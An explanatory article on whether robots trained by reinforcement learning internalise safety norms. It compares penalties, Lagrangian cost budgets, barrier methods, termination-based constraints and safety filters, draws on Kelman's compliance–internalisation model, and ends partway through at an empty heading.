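# Whether robots trained by reinforcement learning internalise safety norms from their training environments

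## What would it mean for a robot to internalise a safety norm?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a program scores the result, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour so that later scores are higher. Engineers use it to teach robots to walk, climb stairs, drive and handle objects. A robot can score well on its task and still hit things, so engineers also build penalties, limits and correcting programs into the training. A safety norm is a standard of conduct that designers want a robot to keep, from a physical limit such as a minimum distance to obstacles to a social rule such as giving way to pedestrians. A robot has internalised the norm if its learned controller follows it without outside enforcement, including in conditions that the training did not contain.

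Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) report in *CBF-RL* that a Unitree G1 humanoid robot walked around an obstacle even though the operator's velocity command would have taken it straight into a collision. The detour alone doesn't show what produced it. The learned controller may have steered around the obstacle, or it may have followed the command while a second program overrode it at every step. No second program was running in this experiment, so Yang and colleagues describe the controller as having internalised the constraint. If a second program had produced the detour, the robot would have avoided the obstacle only while that program was present and working.

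### How a robot learns from scores

The word "reinforcement" comes from experimental psychology. Barto explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that researchers studying animal learning used it for an event that, when it occurs in the right relation to a response, makes that response more likely in the same situation. In a robot's training, this event is a numerical reward.

Training proceeds in short time steps. At each step, the robot's state includes the positions and speeds of its joints and the locations of nearby objects. Its sensors measure that state only partially and with noise. The robot then takes an action, such as setting new target positions for its joints. The policy is the function that turns what the robot senses into an action, and in practice it is nearly always a neural network. On the G1, the policy runs 50 times a second. The policy is the only product of training that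 the robot needs afterwards, so it can operate without the scores or the program that computed them.

After each action, a robot in training can receive a reward, which measures progress on the task, and a cost, which measures harm or the breach of a limit. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) includes a simple example of both in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The state is a list of 17 numbers, and the action is a list of six, one for each joint motor. The reward at each step is the runner's forward speed minus a small penalty for large motor actions. The cost is 1 if the runner exceeds a speed limit of 3.2096 metres per second and 0 otherwise.

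The algorithm evaluates an action by its return, which is the sum of the immediate reward and all later rewards, with each further step counting for slightly less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 100, and a penalty 100 steps away (two seconds at 50 steps a second) counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. The algorithm runs the policy many times, compares the returns, and adjusts the network's weights so that actions with better returns become more probable. The finished network contains no written rule such as "keep half a metre from walls". If the robot does keep half a metre away, it does so because of the combined effect of the rewards, the discount factor and the training conditions.

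Most of this training happens in simulation, because a real humanoid could not withstand thousands of falls. Yang and colleagues ran 4,096 simulated copies at once. A simulator never matches the world exactly, so engineers commonly use domain randomisation, varying friction, mass, delays and sensor noise across the copies so that the policy has to work in varied conditions. Some difference between training conditions and real use still remains, which researchers call distribution shift. Coursey and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover. Engineers can train it under conditions that approximate Mars, but it will meet terrain and weather that the training lacked, and its parts will wear.

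### Budgets and filters

The usual mathematical form for a safety requirement is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It asks for the policy that earns the most reward while its expected cost stays within a budget d:

maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

Here r is reward, c is cost, and E is the average over many runs. With a discount factor of 0.99, speeding at every step of an endless run would give the runner a total discounted cost of 100. If the budget were 5, for illustration, a policy could speed on one step in twenty. It could also speed throughout one run in twenty and keep to the limit in the other nineteen. Both policies satisfy the CMDP's constraint, because it limits only the average cost. Coursey and colleagues call this a soft constraint, which holds in expectation, as opposed to a hard constraint, which the robot must never break.

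A safety filter, by contrast, is a separate component between the policy and the motors that checks each action before the robot carries it out. It passes safe actions unchanged and typically replaces an unsafe one with the closest action that meets its safety condition. If the policy outputs a speed of one metre per second towards a wall and the condition allows at most 0.2, the robot approaches at 0.2. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) searches for the nearest safe action and switches to a fallback policy if it finds none.

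*Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) divides the field into methods that try to embed safety in the policy during training and filters that modify unsafe commands during use. These categories overlap. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, the same filter runs in training and in use, and the policy learns to propose actions that seldom need correction. Yang and colleagues run a filter in training and then remove it. A policy that has always run behind a filter may have learned nearly all of the limit or hardly any of it, and it is impossible to tell which from the robot's safety record while the filter stays on.

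### What the word means for people

Psychologists faced this problem long before roboticists did, because a person can obey a rule without internalising it. The social psychologist Herbert Kelman proposed in the 1950s that social influence works through three processes, and *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006) restates the model. In compliance, a person goes along with others to gain a reward or avoid a punishment that those others control. In identification, the person goes along to maintain a relationship with them. In internalisation, the person accepts the behaviour because it fits values they already hold. Compliant behaviour tends to appear only under surveillance, and behaviour based on identification only when something brings the relationship to mind. Internalised behaviour appears wherever the underlying values are relevant, although competing values sometimes override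 it.

Kelman's test of the model, published in 1958, inferred the process from the conditions under which the behaviour survived. Black college freshmen heard one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the 1954 Supreme Court decision on school segregation. One speaker came across as having power over rewards and penalties, another as attractive, another as credible, and a control speaker as none of these. The students then gave their opinions on three questionnaires: one under the speaker's surveillance, one with the speaker merely in mind, and one with neither. The change of opinion depended on surveillance among students who had heard the powerful speaker, on having the speaker in mind among those who had heard the attractive one, and on neither among those who had heard the credible one.

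In an earlier experiment by Kelman, schoolchildren heard a talk that went against their opinions about comic books and then wrote essays. Those given strong instructions and promised a reward conformed most in their essays, but those given a freer choice changed their attitudes more. Good behaviour under strong enforcement therefore predicted rather poorly what people would think without it.

Sociology has a similar account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), Talcott Parsons held that people who grow up with a norm acquire a stable disposition to conform whatever the consequences, so that external sanctions no longer play any part. Internalisation explains only some human conformity to norms, however. The entry reports that the evidence does not support Parsons's account as a general theory, since people often don't act on their beliefs about what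 they ought to do, and strangers can develop new norms quickly.

Scholars also disagree about how flexible an internalised norm is. Kelman finds internalised behaviour more flexible and more complex than the other kinds. *The interplay of social identity and norm psychology* describes internalised norms as part of what a person wants, motivating action regardless of other incentives, and associates them with less flexible behaviour. The two claims are compatible if they use flexibility in different senses, since a person may adapt a norm to new cases and still be slow to abandon it when it no longer benefits them. Designers would presumably want a robot to be like this, adjusting the distance it keeps to suit the hazard but still respecting a limit when a shortcut offers more reward.

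*How we learn social norms* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that people learn a norm in stages. They gather cues, then adjust their behaviour through social feedback, a stage the paper calls reinforcement learning, and only then integrate the norm with those they already hold. A robot's training need not include this last stage. The same updates that produce the behaviour also store it, so no separate event can be identified as internalisation. Any evidence of internalisation must therefore come from how the policy behaves after training.

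### Is the word a metaphor?

There is reason to doubt that a policy can have norms. A policy maps inputs to actions, and keeping a minimum distance is a regularity in those actions. Definitions of a norm usually require more than regularity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social norms argues that if norms were only recurrent behaviour, we could not distinguish shared rules of fairness from the collective habit of brushing one's teeth in the morning. The encyclopedia article *Norms* reports that no definition is universally accepted, but that many share three components: a rule for or against some behaviour, external sanctions, and a group whose members recognise the norm and feel entitled to enforce it. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* also treats norms as principles that specific groups observe. A robot that trains alone among simulated walls does not belong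 to such a group.

Some researchers add a psychological requirement. In *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, Westra and Andrews call the capacity to acquire, follow and enforce the norms of one's community "ought-thought". Many theorists treat this capacity as the mark of a true norm. Research on software agents has sometimes set a similarly demanding standard. *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* cites a definition of internalisation as a process that takes a norm as input and gives the agent a new goal. Such an agent first accepts the norm, weighing it against its existing desires. The ordinary training of a walking robot has no corresponding step.

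Westra and Andrews point out that theorists disagree about what ought-thought, or thinking about how one ought to act, consists in, and that this has brought the debate over animal norms to an impasse. For example, chimpanzees intervene to prevent infanticide. A theorist who defines norms by the representation of rules would test whether the chimpanzees represent one, but the result would not settle the question for someone who defines norms by feeling or by shared intentions. Westra and Andrews therefore propose to begin with a thinner notion, "normative regularities", which are patterns of conformity that social pressure or sanctions help to maintain, and to leave open which mechanisms produce them. Some of those mechanisms may be quite similar to the robot's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) includes among current theories Matteo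 Colombo's proposal that reinforcement learning systems in people represent norms implicitly, as stored maps of where reward lies in different environments.

Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* argues that agents engage in activity governed by norms or standards, and that the way an agent came about may ground those standards. On this reasoning, a policy shaped by thousands of collision penalties has failed at something when it hits a wall, whereas a rolling stone has not. A robot's history also shows how sanctions can help define a norm even though an internalised norm needs none. Both can be true of the same robot if it is sanctioned during training but not in later use.

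In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) identify as a dogma the hypothesis that all goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising a reward signal. If the hypothesis is right, a safety norm is one more term in a sum, and enough reward elsewhere can outweigh it. People do not usually think a norm against injuring others can be outweighed in this way. The CMDP partly meets this objection by keeping cost separate from reward, but its cost budget still permits some harm.

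The engineering claim that a robot has internalised a safety norm requires only that its policy has a stable disposition to keep a limit. Such a disposition is a real property of the policy and has practical consequences. Sceptics are right that watching a robot walk round an obstacle cannot show that it understands it ought to do so. They are also right that the word "internalised" can mislead. A person who has internalised a rule against hurting people will apply it in a kitchen, a car park or a hospital without separate lessons, and a reader may expect the same of the robot. A claim that a policy has internalised a minimum distance is therefore incomplete unless it states the conditions and pressures under which the policy keeps that distance.

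### Four questions that an experiment can answer

Experimenters can apply Kelman's method to robots by replacing each human condition with a mechanical counterpart. The parallel is loose, but it gives them four questions they can answer without settling what a norm is.

If a robot has internalised a safety norm, it should keep following the norm without enforcement. The robot's counterpart to Kelman's surveillance is the safety filter, and the test is to switch it off. Removing penalties is a weaker test. Once training ends, the policy's weights usually stay fixed and nothing computes a reward, so even a reckless policy runs without penalties. A person may notice that punishment has stopped and change accordingly, but a fixed network cannot learn from the change. It is therefore much better evidence of internalisation if a robot still keeps its distance after losing a filter that used to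 correct its actions than if it does so after the penalties have gone.

One test of whether a robot has internalised a safety norm is whether it still follows the norm in new conditions. In an experiment on a science education programme, Kelman found that attitudes acquired through an appeal to values carried over more readily to other issues than those acquired through an appeal to reference groups. For a robot, the new conditions might be a wet floor, a heavier load, a noisier camera or an obstacle of unfamiliar shape. Experimenters can answer the question only for the conditions they try.

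*Does it remain after further learning?* Kelman also asks what extinguishes a behaviour. Someone who is merely complying stops when they see that the social rewards have changed. If a robot keeps learning, its weights can change, and a new task may reward behaviour that earlier training discouraged. Even without such a conflict, new training can overwrite what the network learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Coursey and colleagues note that it is unclear whether a robot that keeps learning will reliably remember its safety constraints.

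One test is whether the robot responds to the hazard itself or to a cue that accompanied it in training. Suppose every obstacle in a simulator is a grey cylinder. A policy that avoids solid objects and a policy that avoids grey cylinders will then earn identical scores and costs, and they will behave differently only when an obstacle looks different, such as a red box. Identification in Kelman's model is somewhat similar, since the behaviour depends on a reminder of the person who taught it rather than on the matter at hand.

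Different tests of internalisation can give different answers. A delivery robot might keep its distance in the warehouse where it trained, even with the safety filter off, but stop doing so after a week of learning a new route. Describing the norm as internalised or not, without saying which test was used, would leave out the most useful part of the result.

### Safety and incapacity

A robot that never moves would satisfy all four. HalfCheetah's cost is 1 above the speed limit and 0 below it, so a runner lying on its side has a perfect safety record in any conditions, with any filter on or off, without having internalised anything about speed. Damage can have a similar effect. In some phases of the benchmark, Coursey and colleagues remove one of the runner's legs, and the damaged runner might stay under the limit only because it can no longer reach it.

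A low cost score is therefore evidence of a learned norm only if the robot could have broken the limit and had some reason to. The opening case meets both conditions, since the G1 could walk forward and had been commanded to. In simulation, Yang and colleagues count a run as a success only if the agent reaches its goal. In their two-dimensional navigation task, an agent loses 10 points for running out of time and 1 point for hitting an obstacle, although a separate, heavily weighted term also penalises unsafe proposals. Without a penalty for delay, standing still can be the easiest way to avoid a collision, and a learning algorithm may well find it.

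## How does training set a robot's safety margin?

A penalty for delay makes a robot move, and it must then pass obstacles at some distance. Training sets that distance by balancing the progress the robot loses by keeping clear of obstacles against the reward it loses by hitting them. Engineers can penalise collisions by subtracting a set amount from the reward, by capping harm and letting the algorithm find the penalty that meets the cap, or by cutting off the robot's future reward when it breaches a limit.

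### A penalty in the reward

The oldest method multiplies each cost by a weight and subtracts the result from the reward. The learning algorithm then receives one number per step and maximises the sum of these numbers, as it would without any safety requirement.

An invented example, for illustration only, shows what margin comes out. A robot has to pass an obstacle and can choose its clearance, x metres. Each metre costs 1 unit of reward, because the detour takes time, and a collision costs 100. The robot's position is uncertain, so it may hit the obstacle even when it aims to miss, with a chance of e^(−x/σ). The length σ describes the noise: every extra σ of clearance divides the chance of a collision by about 2.7. The expected loss is

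x + 100 e^(−x/σ)

More clearance is worth having for as long as it removes more expected collision cost than it adds in detour. The two effects balance at

x = σ ln(100/σ)

With σ at 0.1 m, the best clearance is 0.69 m, and the robot collides on 0.1 per cent of passes. A designer who finds this too risky might raise the penalty tenfold, to 1,000. The best clearance then rises by only 0.23 m, to 0.92 m, because it depends on the logarithm of the penalty. Doubling the noise in training, to a σ of 0.2 m, would have a larger effect, raising the best clearance to 1.24 m at the original penalty.

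Suppose now that σ was 0.1 m in training but is 0.2 m in use because the real sensors are worse. The network's weights are fixed, so the robot still keeps 0.69 m away. Its chance of a collision rises to about 3.2 per cent, more than thirty times the figure in training. Whether the robot has kept its safety norm depends on how the norm is stated. It still follows "keep 0.69 m away" but now breaks "collide no more than once in a thousand passes". Training fitted the margin to both the noise and the penalty, but the policy has no record of how they were linked.

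The exponential is an assumption. If large position errors were more common than an exponential implies, a higher penalty would increase clearance more than it does here, but clearance would still depend on noise.

Domain randomisation is the usual precaution. If half the simulated copies have a σ of 0.1 m and half have 0.2 m, and the robot cannot tell which kind it is in, the best single clearance is 1.11 m. This is much closer to the best clearance for the noisy copies alone than to that for the quiet ones, because the noisy copies produce nearly all the collisions. The robot is therefore overcautious when noise is low. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, call such conservative controllers a well-known problem of domain randomisation. A policy that can estimate the noise from its recent sensor readings could in principle keep a different margin in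 each case.

### Why the weights are hard to choose

The effect of a penalty depends on its weight relative to the other reward terms. In the clearance example, the best clearance depends on the ratio of the collision penalty to the penalty for each metre of detour. If a designer doubles the reward for speed, so that each metre of detour now carries a penalty of 2, the best clearance falls from 0.69 m to 0.62 m and the chance of a collision doubles, even though the collision penalty hasn't changed. The walking controllers that Kim and colleagues surveyed had between 6 and 14 reward terms, and changing any one of them can alter the effect of the others.

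Kim and colleagues describe a tuning session that took nine rounds of training. They began with a simulated walking robot that earned reward for moving forward faster than one metre per second and for using little torque, the turning force of its motors. The robot walked, but it knocked its body and shanks against the ground and each other, its feet slipped, and it did not trot, which was the gait they wanted. They added a penalty for body contact with a weight of 1, and the contact score fell from 0.32 to 0.21. Raising the weight to 100 lowered the score to 0.02 but more than doubled how much the feet slipped. At 10,000 the contact disappeared. They then added a penalty for slipping. A weight of 1 did not help, and 10,000 stopped the slipping but cut the score for forward speed from 0.96 to 0.78, so they settled on 1,000. The penalty that finally produced a trot made the feet slip slightly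 more.

When the same engineers used limits instead of penalties, they needed three rounds, one for each problem, and the final robot also scored better on speed (0.92 against 0.87). This was a single session run by people with a method to recommend, and someone with more experience of the robot might have guessed the weights sooner. The comparison is still informative because the engineers tried weights from 1 to 10,000, and nothing about the robot indicated in advance which would work.

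Weights also transfer poorly between robots. Kim and colleagues carefully tuned twelve reward terms for Raibo, a four-legged robot, then used them to train ANYmal C, which is twice as heavy and has differently shaped legs. ANYmal C did not follow its speed commands well and swung its hips far from their normal position. One of the twelve terms was meant to prevent that swing, but it was too small to have much effect on the heavier robot. Such problems are slow to find because evaluating one choice of weight takes hours to days of training, even with many simulations running in parallel (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *ECO*).

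Designers respond by specifying the limit itself. The manufacturer's description of a robot gives the maximum speed of each joint and the maximum torque of each motor. An engineer who writes "at most 3 newton metres" doesn't need to know how many units of reward a newton metre is worth. Setting limits still takes some judgement. Kim and colleagues adjusted several thresholds to the size of each robot and set others after looking at training logs, while Huang and colleagues found their energy limit by lowering it step by step. But these limits are in metres, watts and newtons, so an engineer can check them against the machine.

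### A budget with an adjustable penalty

A limit still has to reach the learning algorithm as a number it can optimise. The standard route takes the cost budget of the CMDP and attaches a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which is a penalty weight that the training program adjusts by itself. Huang and colleagues write the objective for their humanoid in this form, shown here for one cost:

maximise over policies, minimise over λ ≥ 0: J_r − λ (J_c − d)

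J_r is the policy's expected discounted reward, J_c its expected discounted cost and d the budget. Training alternates between two steps. It improves the policy with λ held fixed, as if λ were an ordinary penalty weight, and then it updates λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_c − d))

Here η is a small step size. Suppose, again for illustration, that the budget is 5 and η is 0.1. While the policy's cost is 15, each update raises λ by 1, so the penalty for breaches keeps growing. Once the cost has dropped to 3, each update lowers λ by 0.2, and the penalty shrinks. If the most rewarding policy happens to stay under the budget anyway, λ falls to zero and the cost stops influencing training. More commonly, dangerous behaviour earns more reward, so the policy drifts back towards the limit as λ falls, overshoots, and pushes λ up again. If the process settles, the cost equals the budget. The method therefore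 leaves no safety margin, and a designer who wants one has to build it into d.

In the clearance example, the designer could replace the fixed penalty with a budget of one collision per thousand passes. At a σ of 0.1 m, λ settles at 100 and the margin is again 0.69 m. If the designer retrains with σ at 0.2 m, λ rises to 200 and the margin grows to 1.38 m, which holds the collision chance at 0.1 per cent. With the fixed penalty of 100, the margin would have been 1.24 m and the collision chance would have doubled. A budget adapts the margin to the noise only during training, because the multiplier is part of the training program and the finished policy runs without it. A policy trained at 0.1 m and used at 0.2 m keeps its 0.69 m margin and collides on about 3.2 per cent of passes, whichever method set the margin.

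Researchers disagree about how well multipliers work in practice. Kim and colleagues describe Lagrangian methods as sensitive to their starting values and often unstable. Huang and colleagues compared four constrained methods on BRUCE, a child-sized humanoid, and chose the Lagrangian one because it trained quickly and stably and reached the lowest energy use. They report that the real robot used about 2.3 times less energy than with a policy trained on penalties, and about six times less than with a controller that plans steps from a physical model. It also stepped more lightly and shook less, although the training included no term for either. The result shows that a multiplier can shape a real humanoid's gait, but not that it makes the robot safe, because the constraint limited energy use rather than collisions or falls.

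### How hard the algorithm pushes

Kim and colleagues enforced their own limits differently, with a logarithmic barrier. It adds the term log(d − J_c)/t to the objective, where d is the limit, J_c is the policy's cost and t sets the steepness. The pressure to lower the cost is 1/(t(d − J_c)), so it doubles when the gap between the cost and the limit halves. The policy therefore stops short of the limit, at the point where this pressure balances the incentive to earn more reward. A new policy breaks most limits, and the logarithm is undefined when the cost exceeds the limit, so the program begins with each limit slightly above the policy's current cost and tightens it as the policy improves.

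The researchers tested several steepness settings on a simulated Raibo, along with a rival method, P3O, which penalises a cost only when it exceeds the limit. Two of the costs were how often joints left their permitted range and how fast, on average, the feet slid on the ground.

| Training method | Joints out of range (limit 0.025) | Sliding of feet in m/s (limit 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier, t = 10 | 0.004 | 0.07 |
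| Barrier, t = 100 | 0.015 | 0.15 |
| Barrier, t = 1,000 | 0.023 | 0.20 |
| P3O | 0.025 | 0.20 |

The written limits were the same in every row, but the robot's actual reserve ranged from most of the limit to none. The robot trained with the gentlest barrier followed commands less well, and the one trained with the steepest exceeded a separate limit on unwanted body motion. Someone who watched only the finished robots might think the first was cautious and the second reckless, although an engineer had only changed a setting that has nothing to do with joints or feet.

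Kim and colleagues trained seven simulated robots with t at 100. Six had four legs and one had two, and they weighed between 11 and 135 kg. Each had eleven limits and three reward terms, and only the torque weight had to be adjusted between robots. All seven met their limits. On Raibo, doubling the reward weight for low torque or for smooth motion changed the behaviour without breaking any limit, a protection that a penalty alone does not provide.

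Kim and colleagues then took Raibo outdoors and recorded about 25 minutes of sensor data on a hiking route and a campus route. The costs for joint angle, joint speed and torque were 0.007, 0.001 and 0.002, all well below the limit of 0.025. The check covered only what the robot's own sensors measure directly, so it did not show how often the real Raibo's body hit something. They set the limit slightly above zero because policies act with some randomness during training, which makes a limit of exactly zero hard to satisfy. For body contact, on a controller that acts 100 times a second, 0.025 permits an average of two or three control steps with contact every second. The simulated Raibo stayed far below that, at 0.002. A policy can also meet a limit on an average while causing rare disasters, an objection that Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) raise against CMDPs in general in *Provably Optimal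 Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*.

Kim and colleagues applied the joint limits to a "teacher" policy, which had information available only in simulation, such as the friction of the ground. They then trained a "student" policy to copy the teacher's actions using the robot's own sensors. The student learned by imitation alone, with no reward, budget or barrier, yet it kept to the joint limits on the outdoor trail. Whatever the teacher had learned about those limits was therefore present in its actions, and a second network could learn it by copying them.

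### Cutting off future reward

Engineers have long ended a simulated run when the robot falls. This penalises falling without anyone having to choose a weight for the penalty, because the robot loses all the reward it would otherwise have collected. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, that loss is about 100.

Treating every limit the same way fails on a complicated robot. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) set more than 60 limits for Solo-12, a light four-legged robot. When they ended the reward at any breach, the simulated robot learned nothing and its total reward was zero. They suggest that an untrained robot is always breaking some limit, so no run lasts long enough to provide useful information.

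Their method, Constraints as Terminations, makes the ending probabilistic. A breach ends the stream of reward with a probability δ that grows with the size of the breach:

δ = the largest, over all limits i, of p_i × min(1, c_i / m_i)

Here c_i is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i, m_i is a running average of the worst recent excess, and p_i is the highest probability allowed for that limit. The program multiplies the current reward and all later ones by 1 − δ instead of stopping the simulation at random. The effect is the same on average, but the simulated robot keeps walking and can learn how to recover.

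Solo-12's motors have a torque limit of 3 newton metres. Suppose that p is 0.25 and the worst recent excess was 2 newton metres. An excess of 1 newton metre then gives a δ of 0.125, and the robot loses an eighth of its future reward. Once the robot improves and its worst recent excess shrinks to 1 newton metre, it loses a quarter for the same breach, so the standard tightens automatically as behaviour improves. Because the formula takes only the largest term, a robot that breaks two limits at once is penalised only for the breach that gives the higher probability.

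Chane-Sane and colleagues set p to 1 for collisions of the knees or body and for hard footfalls. For the remaining limits, including torque, they raised p from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so that the robot could explore early on and would face stricter enforcement later. When they set p to 1 for every limit, learning failed completely because strict enforcement from the first step left no behaviour to improve.

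On flat ground in simulation, the finished policy exceeded the torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time. A policy the researchers trained with their own version of P3O exceeded it 8 per cent of the time and earned less reward. They then ran the method on the real Solo-12 over an obstacle course with stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as the robot. They rewarded the robot for following the speed command in one version of the method, and made following it an additional limit in another.

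| Version on the real robot | Obstacles crossed | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Speed command as a reward | 79.4% | 0.5% |
| Speed command as a limit | 90.6% | 1.7% |
| Speed command as a reward, posture limits active everywhere | 34.4% | 3.7% |

Most of the gap between the first two versions comes from climbing the stairs sideways, where the first succeeded in 42.5 per cent of attempts and the second in 85 per cent. The first version often did not climb at all. This may partly explain why it broke the torque limit less often, although it also did slightly better on the front stairs, where it never failed and broke the limit only 0.08 per cent of the time. The last row concerns limits on posture and gait that Chane-Sane and colleagues normally switched off on rough ground. One of them kept the body level, which a robot climbing a platform cannot do. Enforcing it there more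 than halved the success rate and produced more torque breaches, so a limit that suits one terrain can make a robot less safe on another.

### What termination charges for

Unlike a fixed penalty, termination takes away a share of the robot's expected future reward when it breaches a limit, so a robot that expects little reward has little to lose. If its rewards are negative on balance, it gains by ending the run early, and training will teach it to break the limits. Designers therefore keep rewards at or above zero. *SoloParkour* (2024), which applies the method to a robot that sees its terrain, adds a bonus of 0.5 at every step and raises any negative total to zero. With a discount factor of 0.99, such a bonus adds 50 units to the value of an endless run. It therefore also works as a safety penalty, because a breach that is certain to end the run loses the robot 50 more units.

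Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general form of this. A constant added to the reward contributes exactly that constant times the probability of "surviving", meaning that no breach has ended the stream of reward by a randomly chosen moment. Termination thus controls a survival probability, whereas a CMDP controls a sum of costs. Milosevic and colleagues construct a case with two states and two actions in which the survival probability stays fixed while the total cost grows without limit. This can happen because each further breach removes less reward. After ten breaches at a δ of 0.25, about 6 per cent of the future reward is left, and the eleventh breach takes a quarter of that, so a robot that is going to breach often anyway has almost no reason to stop at ten. Milosevic and colleagues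 conclude that termination suits limits that apply at each moment, such as the load on a joint, and that a budget suits quantities that add up, such as fuel or total exposure to a hazard.

Penalties and termination can also work against each other. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, found this problem while training a simulated four-legged robot with an arm for work on the Moon. Engineers usually add small penalties for wasted power and jerky motion. Termination multiplies the whole reward, including these penalties, by 1 − δ. A penalty of 4 becomes 2 when δ is 0.5 and disappears when δ is 1. A robot tends to draw too much power just as it breaks a power limit, so the penalty shrinks when it is most needed. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues rewrite each penalty as a bonus for good behaviour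 that never drops below zero, so that a breach can only reduce the reward. Trained this way, their robot spent up to ten times less time over its softer limits than one trained without limits, and it never broke a hard limit. They tested it only in simulation, on softer ground than any it had trained on.

Total costs can be misleading when comparing methods if one of them ends episodes early. A robot that falls in the first second of a terminated run accumulates no further costs, so its total can look better than that of a robot that stumbles on for a minute. *LOCU* (2026), which tests ways of handling several limits at once, avoids this problem by running every episode to its full length and freezing the state and reward after a fall.

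Termination has spread quickly because adding it to an ordinary training program takes only a few changed lines. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) uses it to train Bolt, a two-legged robot that balances on points instead of flat feet, and transfers the policy to the real machine. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) uses it to limit the forces between foot and ground, which a simulator cannot simply cap as it caps a motor's torque.

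In one case, a margin learned through Constraints as Terminations fitted the training conditions better than the real robot. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* describes a Unitree H1 humanoid whose walking policy learned its joint, torque and ankle-collision limits this way. Without a safety filter, the policy exceeded the torque limits about 3 times a second in simulation and about 9 times a second on the real robot. The mass in the H1's official model was wrong by more than 8 kg, over a tenth of the robot's weight, and the engineers could correct it only approximately.

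## Where does a robot's tolerance for risk come from?

The distance a robot learns to keep from obstacles depends on how noisy its training is, and some of that noise comes from the learning algorithm. A robot that always took the action with the best estimated return would never find out whether another action was better, so the algorithm makes it try others occasionally, which researchers call exploration. Exploring near an obstacle can cause an accident, and algorithms differ in whether they count such accidents when they estimate an action's value. A robot can therefore learn to be cautious or bold even though no one specified an attitude to risk.

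### Walking beside a cliff

The standard illustration is a grid in *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. A learner starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right, and the cells between those corners are a cliff. It moves one cell up, down, left or right at a time and loses 1 point per move. If it steps into the cliff, it loses 100 points and returns to the start. The learner picks a direction at random on one move in ten, on average, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. This rule is called ε-greedy, with ε = 0.1. The usual version, which *Numerical Computing with Python* reproduces in code, has four rows and twelve columns and does not discount later points. The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 moves, while a route along the top row takes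 17.

Sutton and Barto compare two algorithms, SARSA and Q-learning. Both keep a table with a number Q(s, a) for every cell s and action a, which estimates the total reward still to come. After each move, both shift the estimate part of the way towards a target. If r is the reward just received and s′ is the next cell, the targets are

SARSA: r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a), taken over all actions a

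In SARSA, a′ is the action the learner takes next, which may be random. Q-learning uses the best action available in the next cell, whether or not the learner takes it.

In a cell on the edge, the learner steps off the cliff by accident 2.5 per cent of the time, because a tenth of its moves are random and a quarter of those go down. SARSA's estimates include these falls, which subtract about 2.5 points for each edge cell the learner passes through. The edge route has ten such cells, so it loses roughly 25 points to falls, while a detour of four moves loses only 4 points, at 1 point per move. SARSA therefore learns a longer route, away from the edge. Q-learning's target leaves out the falls because stepping down is never the best action in an edge cell. It learns the 13-move route, and as long as exploration continues, the learner falls on more than a fifth of its crossings. In *Comparison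 of Q-learning and SARSA Reinforcement Learning Models on Cliff Walking Problem*, Zhong reran both algorithms and also found that SARSA took extra steps to keep away from the cliff.

Suppose an engineer now switches exploration off and freezes both tables. Neither policy makes random moves any more, so the Q-learning policy walks along the edge without falling. The SARSA policy doesn't fall either, but it still takes the longer route it learned when a random move could send it over the edge.

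SARSA loses its caution if the engineer lets learning continue long enough as exploration fades. According to *Temporal-Difference Learning*, SARSA converges on an optimal policy provided that it keeps trying every action in every cell and its choices become greedy in the limit, for example with ε equal to 1/t after t steps. On this grid, the optimal policy is the edge route. SARSA stays cautious if learning stops before exploration has faded.

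Reducing exploration can change the learned policy even if exploration doesn't stop altogether. A textbook section, *On-Policy Learning*, gives SARSA's value estimates for another small grid, where one way out of the first cell leads towards a hazard. The hazard carries a penalty of 100, according to *CPSC 422, Lecture 10* (2021), from a University of British Columbia course that uses the same grid. With 20 per cent exploration, the estimate is 9.27 for the safer direction and 7.90 for the one towards the hazard. With 10 per cent exploration and the same grid and penalties, the estimates are 13.04 and 13.95, so the best policy now heads towards the hazard.

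The source of the randomness also matters. If a wind sometimes blew the learner off the cliff, Q-learning would account for those falls, because they would sometimes follow even the best action. Q-learning leaves out only the randomness that the learner adds itself. Many walking robots learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves a policy using runs produced by that policy, including its random variation. By the same reasoning, their safety margins should allow for exploration as SARSA's does, even though engineers commonly switch the variation off on the real robot. The cliff-walking example doesn't show how large the leftover margin would be on a legged robot.

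### Why a bad start lasts

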